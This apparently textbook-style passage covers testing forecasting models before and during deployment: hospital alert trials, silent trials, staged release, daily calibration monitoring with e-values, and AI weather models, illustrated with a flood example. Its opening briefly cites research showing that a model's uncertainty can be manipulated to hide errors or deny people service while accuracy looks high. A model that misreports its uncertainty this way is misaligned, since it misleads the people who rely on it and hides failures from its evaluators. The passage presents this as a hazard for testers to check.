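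Abstention helps only if the model's errors fall mostly among the cases it declines. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on models that abstain, Rabanser (2025) explains that calibration alone can't correct a model that ranks its cases wrongly by uncertainty. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while its accuracy stays high. Testers should therefore check how many cases the model declines, which ones, and whom they affect.

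Hospitals already use this idea. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model that labels patients "indeterminate" when its predictions are uncertain, instead of raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms. Whether this also makes patients safer depends on how nurses respond to the indeterminate cases.

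### How people respond to forecasts

All these calculations assume that the officer follows the rule. Hospital staff often don't act on alerts. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 35,627 ward admissions, a model raised a high-risk alert for 2,906 patients, and staff reassessed or treated 48% of them within 24 hours. Staff were free to decide, and some may have been right to do nothing. But if the river officer acted on a random half of the eight warnings, the expected cost of the 100 days would triple, from $400,000 to $1.2 million.

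People may also never look at the forecast. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* tested a model that estimates a kidney transplant patient's risk of losing the organ within a year. The researchers randomly assigned 76 patients to usual care or to care with the estimate available in their records, hoping the estimate would lead to more conversations about what to do if the transplant failed. These conversations took place with 39% of patients in the estimate group and 40% in the usual-care group. With so few patients, the true difference could be about 20 percentage points in either direction, but feedback from users suggested low uptake and an awkward fit with their work.

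People can also rely too heavily on a model. Abdelqader and colleagues cite experiments in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists of all experience levels when they read mammograms, especially inexperienced ones. They also cite a randomized trial in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone did better than both groups. Diagnosis differs from forecasting, but the trial suggests that a team's performance can't be reliably estimated from the model's alone.

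Too many false alarms can make people ignore correct ones. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review, found this repeatedly with medication alerts, where frequent, unspecific warnings wore down clinicians' trust even when the prediction was accurate. Only 13 of the records it examined (4.7%) reported verified measures of how the work changed, which is too little evidence to predict how crews will behave after six false flood warnings.

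Nor can a trial that compares an alert with no alert show whether people decide better when they see the uncertainty. That takes an experiment in which only the display differs. The developers could ask 20 officers from several towns to judge 60 simulated evenings each, with known flood probabilities. On a random half, the officers would see only the most likely peak, and on the rest they would also see the flood probability. The result would be the difference in how often they made the cheaper choice. If that difference varied between officers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its average would have a standard error of

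15/√20 ≈ 3.4 points,

and the experiment would detect a true gain of ten points about four times in five. On some further evenings, the forecast could be badly wrong while the radar showed heavy rain, to see who noticed. Officers at a desk know that nobody will be flooded, so the experiment can compare displays better than it can predict behavior at night.

### Trials of hospital alerts

Only a comparison of outcomes with and without the forecasts tests the whole sequence from forecast to harm. Hospitals have made this comparison in many trials of models that predict when a patient will deteriorate.

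One of the most favorable trials tested CONCERN, a system that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes, and the system learns from these patterns in their records. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to use the system or continue as usual. Nurses and doctors in the units using it saw a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list, updated hourly.

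The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. In the units with the icon, 181 patients (0.55%) died, compared with 265 (0.95%) in the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that this is about one death fewer for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower (95% interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which is consistent with staff acting sooner.

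The usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive-care units and the other group nine, so the adjusted figure is more reliable than the raw one. The analysis also stopped at each patient's first event, so it left out deaths that followed sepsis or an unplanned transfer. But the extra transfers amounted to only 0.18% of stays, and even if all those patients had died, their deaths would account for less than half of the difference in deaths between the groups. Rossetti and colleagues also report an 11.2% shorter stay, but their averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours imply 8.6%.

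A similar idea failed in Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. On an 85-bed heart ward, staff had a display showing how each patient's risk was changing, but only for some beds. The score was informative, since patients with a large spike stayed 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 for those without one. Yet over 10,422 visits, Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no change in the main outcome, hours free of events such as death, cardiac arrest or emergency surgery.

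The negative result is uncertain. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, and sicker patients tended to go to those beds. The analysis dropped patients when they moved, which weakened the randomization. The display was passive and required no particular response, but this probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because CONCERN succeeded with an icon that didn't interrupt anyone either, and its hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to deterioration. CONCERN may have succeeded because it showed doctors the nurses' concerns, which they might otherwise have missed, but the two trials differ in too many ways to establish this.

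An older trial shows more clearly that accurate alerts may not benefit patients. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), patients who triggered an alert were 8.9 times as likely to die as those who did not. The researchers sent the alerts to the nurse manager on only some wards, and patients who triggered alerts died or went to intensive care just as often on those wards as on the others. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* sent alerts directly to a rapid response team instead. Among its 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts went to the team were moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others.

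Treatment did change in two other trials, and deaths fell. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial with 15,965 patients in which a model warned doctors when a heart recording indicated high risk. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 3.6% of all patients in that group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference in deaths was only just statistically significant. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* describes a trial that switched on sepsis alerts in 45 wards in random order. Doctors who saw an alert were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids, and deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15%. These alerts used a short bedside score, so a simple forecast can help if people act on it.

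But a change in treatment doesn't guarantee a better outcome. *Year in Review 2025* describes a pilot trial with 150 lung-surgery patients, in which a model predicted low blood pressure and doctors followed a set procedure to prevent it. Episodes of low blood pressure were fewer and shorter with the model, but kidney injury did not decline. Kidney injury occurred in five of 75 patients with the model and three of 71 without it, too few cases to rule out a benefit or a harm.

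Measures of speed can also overstate an alert's benefit. In a Thai trial covered by *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Al-Juhani and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of sepsis warnings in emergency departments and found high accuracy but inconsistent evidence that patients did better.

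### Why the comparison should be random

Studies without randomization often report large benefits, but these are harder to interpret. The cardiac-arrest study compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with those they did not. Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. The response could look protective even if it had no effect, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little chance of being reassessed first and could easily end up in the second group.

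Another weakness of comparisons over time is that other conditions can change too. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a US hospital group, says deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced an AI warning system in 11 hospitals, but staffing, treatments and the mix of patients could also have changed over that period. The developers of the river model would face the same problem if they compared flood losses before and after its adoption, because a dry winter could reduce losses even if the model had no effect.

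### An accurate model that loses money

Accurate forecasts don't always benefit patients, and some of the reasons lie outside the model. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists forecasts that arrive too late, repeat what clinicians already know, trigger too many alerts, encourage the wrong treatment or don't fit into the working day. It adds that a model only slightly better at ranking patients can be valuable if it identifies the point at which treatment should change.

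Repeating what people already know can be enough to remove the benefit. Suppose that over 1,000 days with 20 floods, the town's hydrologist warns before 16 floods and the model before 18, but 15 of these are the same floods. The model then adds only three correct warnings, worth

3 × $950,000 = $2.85 million.

The model catches 90% of floods but, at the rate seen in the test, also gives 60 false warnings. If the hydrologist would have given none of those false warnings, they cost $3 million, and adding the model to the hydrologist's warnings loses the town $150,000. If the hydrologist would have given half of them anyway, adding the model gains the town $1.35 million. The model's detection rate and calibration cannot show which case applies, so the testers need the hydrologist's own record for the same days.

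A randomized trial could measure the benefit directly, but one town couldn't run it alone. Suppose crews now fail to raise the barriers in time for 30% of floods, and using the model would cut that to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 118 floods in each group, which would take 13 towns five winters. It would need more floods if the same storms flood several towns. The towns could learn sooner whether the forecasts change what crews do by recording the hour when crews raise the barriers, but they would still have to show that raising them earlier keeps more water out.

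## Silent trials, staged release and monitoring

The river model could run every evening for a winter before anyone in the town acts on its forecasts. In a silent trial, a model makes live forecasts that the developers record but do not show to the people who decide. The duty officer keeps relying on the hydrologist, so a bad forecast from the model harms nobody. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" as other names for the practice in hospitals in *Artificial intelligence in context*.

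For the river, the trial would run like this:

1. Freeze the model, as for a test at a new site.
2. Connect the model to the live feeds it would use in service, and run it at 6 p.m.
3. Save each predictive distribution in a log that nobody can edit, with the time it was ready. If no forecast appears, log that too.
4. Log the hydrologist's warning for the same evening. The hydrologist must not see the model's forecast first.
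5. Add the peak once the gauge reading is final, and score both forecasters.
6. End the trial on a date fixed in advance. The dated document may allow an earlier end for serious faults, but not for good results, because a lucky first month would then count as a pass.

One winter, from October to March, has 182 evenings and brings three or four floods, far short of the 29 that the town's claim requires. It's long enough to reveal most practical faults. If a fault occurs independently on one evening in 100, the probability of seeing it at least once is

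1 − 0.99¹⁸² ≈ 0.84.

The developers also need a rule for an evening when the model gives an 80% flood probability and the hydrologist expects no flood. Withholding the forecast to protect the experiment would be hard to defend. The town could name someone outside the team who may pass on any forecast above a stated probability. If that person passes one on, the developers would leave that evening out of the comparison with the hydrologist, because the hydrologist's warning would no longer be independent of the model.

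### Faults that appear only in live use

Archives usually contain tidy data, so a backtest can miss faults like these:

| Fault | What happens live | What the archive contains |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | The radar file arrives at 6:10 p.m., after the model has run | The file, with no record of when it came |
| Missing data | A storm cuts the power to a rain gauge | Readings that the operator filled in later |
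| Changed units | Rain arrives in inches, so 51 millimeters becomes 2 | Millimeters throughout |
| Wrong clock | The clocks go back and the 6 p.m. job runs at 5 | Correct times |
| Delay | The forecast takes 40 minutes and the crews have gone home | Nothing about computing time |
| Outage | The server fails during the storm | Inputs for every evening |

The noon run of the US weather service's global model finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the National Hurricane Center issues its forecast (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The center's forecasters therefore use an earlier run, adjusted to match the storm's current position and strength. A backtest that used the noon run would overstate what they could have known at the time.

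Even a few outages can matter a lot. If the river model fails to run on five evenings out of 182, it is available 97% of the time, but if the same storms cause outages and floods, those five evenings could include two of the winter's floods. Testers should include such evenings in the results and score them by what the fallback would have done.

### A kidney model that failed on live images

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to estimate which swollen kidneys in infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Many swollen kidneys recover without treatment. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the recorded data. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on new patients without showing the results to the treating doctors. Its AUC was 0.50 over 523 kidney examinations of 150 patients, no better than guessing.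 At its chosen threshold, the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were on average 35 weeks old instead of 61, and whose obstructed kidneys were more often on the right. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

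The team had found this remedy by studying the same 523 examinations, so they needed fresh data to confirm it. They retrained the model with the first trial's data and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations of 202 patients. The AUC returned to about its backtest level, at 0.91 to 0.92, but the model flagged about 300 of the 636 kidneys that had no obstruction, or nearly half, compared with 31% in the backtest. It also found nearly all the obstructed kidneys, so the hospital might accept the extra false alarms, but the AUC alone would not have revealed them.

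Some silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met its criteria. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the model's outputs against what doctors established in the clinic. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, but an international project is now developing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Until those are available, a buyer told that a model has passed a silent trial should ask how the testers determined the outcomes.

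### Live trials of weather models

Weather services can test models live more easily than hospitals can, since they learn within days how each forecast turned out. ECMWF put its machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on July 1, 2025, after a phase of real-time testing. Rabier writes in *ECMWF Newsletter #184* that an experimental version had already been available for some time. But ECMWF's *Webinar* (2025) describes the operational version as a new model, not an upgrade of the experimental one. Running the experimental version could show that the data feeds worked, but the new model's accuracy had to be tested separately.

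*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares a year of forecasts from AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble, with those of the physics-based ensemble. The forecasts run from March 2024 to February 2025, after the AI ensemble's training data ended in 2023. The AI ensemble was up to 25% better on some measures but worse at forecasting wind speed near the ground. Its spread was too wide for several quantities higher in the atmosphere, and it sometimes produced unrealistic pressures and temperatures over mountains. In April 2025, a storm brought up to 446 millimeters of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and the AI ensemble underestimated it more.

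ECMWF released the model despite these faults, but it runs the new ensemble alongside the physics-based one and keeps a public list of known issues. Users who care about wind can therefore keep using the older system.

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the center's official Atlantic forecasts of storm position from 12 to 72 hours ahead, while the official forecasts were generally more accurate than the other models. The comparison leaves out the season's first two storms because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available, and forecasts from some other AI models did not reliably arrive on time. The trial was not silent because the center's forecasters could see the AI forecasts, so their own forecasts were not an independent comparison.

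DeepMind's model did well again in 2026. By September it was more accurate on storm position than the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October it correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed toward Louisiana (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Isaias was the year's only Atlantic hurricane, so that success is a single case. The 2025 record is broader, but its 240 Atlantic forecasts came from only 13 named storms, or about 18 per storm.

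Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model forecast storm position better than its physics-based counterpart in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. A live trial is therefore evidence only about the quantity it scored. The river model could likewise forecast the peak level well but get its timing wrong.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

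Nobody acts on the forecasts in a silent trial, so it can't show whether the officer would trust them or what would happen next. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families and also found that a prediction took less than a minute to produce, but neither the survey nor the timing shows what doctors would do with the prediction. Showing that requires a comparison, such as a randomized trial.

Acting on forecasts also changes the outcomes that developers use to check them. Suppose several towns score the model by whether water enters the houses. On 200 evenings the model gives a 10% probability of flooding, which would be exactly right if nobody acted. The barriers stop nine floods in ten.

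| | Barriers stay down | Barriers go up every time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 10% | 10% |
| Evenings with water in the houses | 20 | 2 |
| Observed frequency | 10% | 1% |
| Total cost | $20 million | $12 million |

With the barriers up, the forecasts look ten times too high. If the developers lower them to 1% to correct this apparent error, the forecasts fall below the threshold, the barriers stay down and the 20 floods return, at an extra cost of $8 million.

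The simplest remedy is to score forecasts against an outcome that the response can't change. The barriers keep water out of the houses but do not lower the river at the gauge, so the gauge still records the peak the model should have forecast. This would not work if officials responded to warnings by holding back water at the dam. The river level also doesn't measure the harm itself. In medicine there is often no such outcome, because treatment changes the patient's condition.

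Developers can also estimate what would have happened without the response. If the barriers stop 90% of floods, two floods with the barriers up imply 2/0.1 = 20 without them. If the barriers stop only 80%, the same two floods imply ten, and the model's forecasts are twice as high as they should be. The estimate depends heavily on how accurately the town knows what share of floods its barriers stop.

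Leaving the barriers down on some randomly chosen evenings would avoid that assumption but increase expected losses. With a flood probability of 10%, the expected loss is $100,000 with the barriers down and $60,000 with them up, including the cost of protection. Leaving them down on 20 such evenings would add an average of $800,000 in losses and leave people unprotected, while providing evidence from only about two floods. The two choices have about the same expected loss when the forecast is near 5.6%, the threshold for raising barriers that work nine times in ten. Choosing at random is easier to justify there, but it provides evidence only about forecasts near the threshold.

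### Releasing the model in stages

A staged release limits the harm a faulty model can do while the evidence is still thin. The river model's release could have four stages:

| Stage | Who decides about the barriers | Go to the next stage if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, one winter | The hydrologist, as now | At most three forecasts are late or missing, and coverage passes | The model or its inputs change |
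| Second warning | The barriers go up if the hydrologist or the model warns | The model has warned before enough floods to support the claim, with a tolerable number of false warnings | Crews begin to turn out late, or a monitor raises an alarm |
| One district | The model, with the hydrologist on call | Two winters pass without a serious fault | One flood comes without a warning |
| Whole town | The model, with the hydrologist on call | – | One flood comes without a warning |

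The second stage provides the main protection because adding the model can't remove a warning the town would otherwise have had, as long as the hydrologist stays as careful as before. The main drawback is false warnings. At the rate seen in the test, there would be about 11 a winter, which would add $550,000 in costs if the hydrologist would have given none of them without the model. The risk would be far greater if the model decided alone from the first winter. At a miss rate of 78%, which the test could not rule out, the town would have almost three unannounced floods a winter.

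This stage may last the eight or so winters that the town's claim requires, although evidence from similar rivers could shorten it. The developers can keep scoring the model against the gauge readings throughout.

The National Hurricane Center also adopted DeepMind's model in stages. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the center used the model live for a season before adding it to some of its blended forecasts in 2026. Dan Brown, a senior official there, said that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists still decide which ones to trust for each storm.

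A model needs new tests whenever it, or anything that supplies its inputs, is updated. Before a planned upgrade of its physics-based model in 2026, ECMWF found that its AI model, AIFS ENS, performed worse when it started from the new version's data, even though AIFS ENS itself had not changed. ECMWF trained a second version of AIFS ENS partly on the new data and introduced both upgrades on May 12, 2026. The preparations included a period of real-time running and about a month of final testing. ECMWF also told all users to test the new data because formats and file names would change. A change from capitals to lower case in a file name, for example, could prevent a river model from loading its rain forecast.

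Before switching to a new version of its model, the town should run it silently beside the old one and repeat the backtest and stress tests. It will want to keep the old version as a fallback, but the ECMWF case shows that the old version may be the one that fails if the inputs have changed. The town therefore also needs a fallback that does not use the model at all.

### Checking calibration every day

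After release, the developers will want to check coverage daily. They can't use a fixed-sample test, because a 5% test repeated every evening would eventually reject even a calibrated model. Valentin recommends e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is calibrated. It works like the stake of a bettor who starts with $1 and bets every day, at fair odds, that the river will leave the 90% interval. If the model is calibrated, the probability that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20.

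To calculate it, the developers choose an alternative coverage p, such as 80%, that would worry them. Each day they multiply the running total by

- p/0.90 ≈ 0.89 if the peak falls inside the interval
- (1 − p)/0.10 = 2 if it falls outside.

For a calibrated model, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. The developers can check the total as often as they like without raising that probability.

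After the river's 100 days, with 84 peaks inside their intervals and 16 outside, the total is

(0.80/0.90)⁸⁴ × 2¹⁶ ≈ 3.3,

well short of 20, although the one-sided fixed-sample test rejected the same result at the 5% level. Even an alternative of 84%, chosen with hindsight, would give only 5.6. The freedom to check every day costs some power to detect faults.

The choice of alternative affects how quickly an alarm comes. Dividing ln 20 by the average daily growth in the logarithm of the total gives a rough waiting time, which is slightly too short because the total usually overshoots 20:

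| True coverage | Days to an alarm, alternative of 80% | Days to an alarm, alternative of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 23 |
| 80% | 67 | 85 |
| 85% | 777 | 245 |

Valentin tried the method on a simulated robot that drifted in a way its position-tracking software did not account for. With the largest drift, the monitor raised an alarm in nine of 20 runs, after a median of about 143 steps. The other 11 runs ended at 500 steps without an alarm. The monitor checked the error in a random direction at each step. Valentin notes that checking along the worst direction would have raised alarms sooner, but someone would have to know that direction in advance.

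A long period of good coverage can also delay an alarm. During a winter with 90% coverage, the total typically shrinks to about 0.001. If coverage then fell to 80%, the alarm would take about 220 days to sound instead of 67. Restarting the total from 1 every October avoids this delay, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm, and the combined chance over ten winters can be up to 40%.

The guarantee also assumes that a calibrated model has a 90% chance of covering each day's peak, regardless of what happened on earlier days. Misses on the river cluster, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that the model misses too often overall. The developers should check the sequence of misses for clustering before retraining the model.

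The same method can monitor missed floods. To test the claim that the model warns before 90% of floods against an alternative of 50%, the town multiplies the total by 5 after each miss and by about 0.56 after each success. Two misses in a row give 25 and set off the alarm. The town can also decide in advance to suspend the model after a single miss.

### Late outcomes and early alarms

Error monitoring can use only outcomes that are already known. The river's peak is usually known the next day, but doctors may follow a child with a swollen kidney for several years before they can be sure that no operation is needed.

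Early outcomes can also mislead. Suppose ten of 100 children will need surgery, all within six months, while the other 90 need two years of scans to rule it out. After six months, the only known outcomes are the ten operations, so the 10% risk that a model correctly gave each child looks far too low. Counting every forecast after the same waiting period, here two years, avoids this, but then any alarm comes at least two years after the forecasts that triggered it. On the river, the developers should likewise leave a forecast open when a lost gauge delays confirmation of the outcome.

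An input alarm compares new readings with the training data, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It could have caught the kidney model's file format problem, or rain reported in inches, before the first forecast. But it can miss a conditional shift, such as one caused by a new dam, and it would have detected little wrong in the air-sensor data while coverage fell. Input alarms also react to harmless changes, such as a wetter month that the model handles well.

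An alarm on forecast errors can detect the effect of the new dam, but only after a run of bad forecasts, one of which might be for a flood. The town therefore needs alarms on both inputs and errors. After an input alarm, the hydrologist can take over forecasting for the night. After an error alarm, the town should stop relying on the model until someone has found the cause.

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) proposes a way to warn of safety violations before they happen in machines that must react in seconds. In one example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway and must stay within five meters of the centerline. A second model forecasts how close the aircraft will come to that limit and raises a warning based on the pessimistic end of its predictive distribution. The aircraft can then switch to a simpler,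 trusted component or stop. The method worked well in simulation, but the monitor is itself an uncertainty-aware forecasting model, so it needs the same tests as any other.

### Experimenting on the public

Critics can object that staged release exposes people in the first district to a risk, without their consent, so that others can learn from it. Getting each person's consent is impractical when a flood barrier protects a whole street. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent trials complicate informed consent too, because doctors never see the model's predictions, even those that could help a patient.

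One argument for staged release is that the usual alternative, releasing a model everywhere at once, exposes more people and produces less evidence if nobody records the outcomes. The same review cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices had support from prospective clinical trials. But this argument justifies a staged release only if the release limits the harm and someone will stop it when it goes wrong.

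Several conditions make the reply stronger. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires an ethics board review and checks for bias across patient groups during the silent stage, and documented stress tests before the next stage. The town council should also publish the plan, give someone outside the project the power to stop it, and agree beforehand who pays if a new procedure leads to a loss. It should not select the first district for having the residents least likely to complain.

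The second-warning stage meets the objection fairly well, because residents keep every warning they would have had before. Letting the model decide alone in one district is harder to justify, since residents there could miss a warning that their neighbors still receive. The council should ask those residents first and be able to show them the record of floods the model has already forecast.
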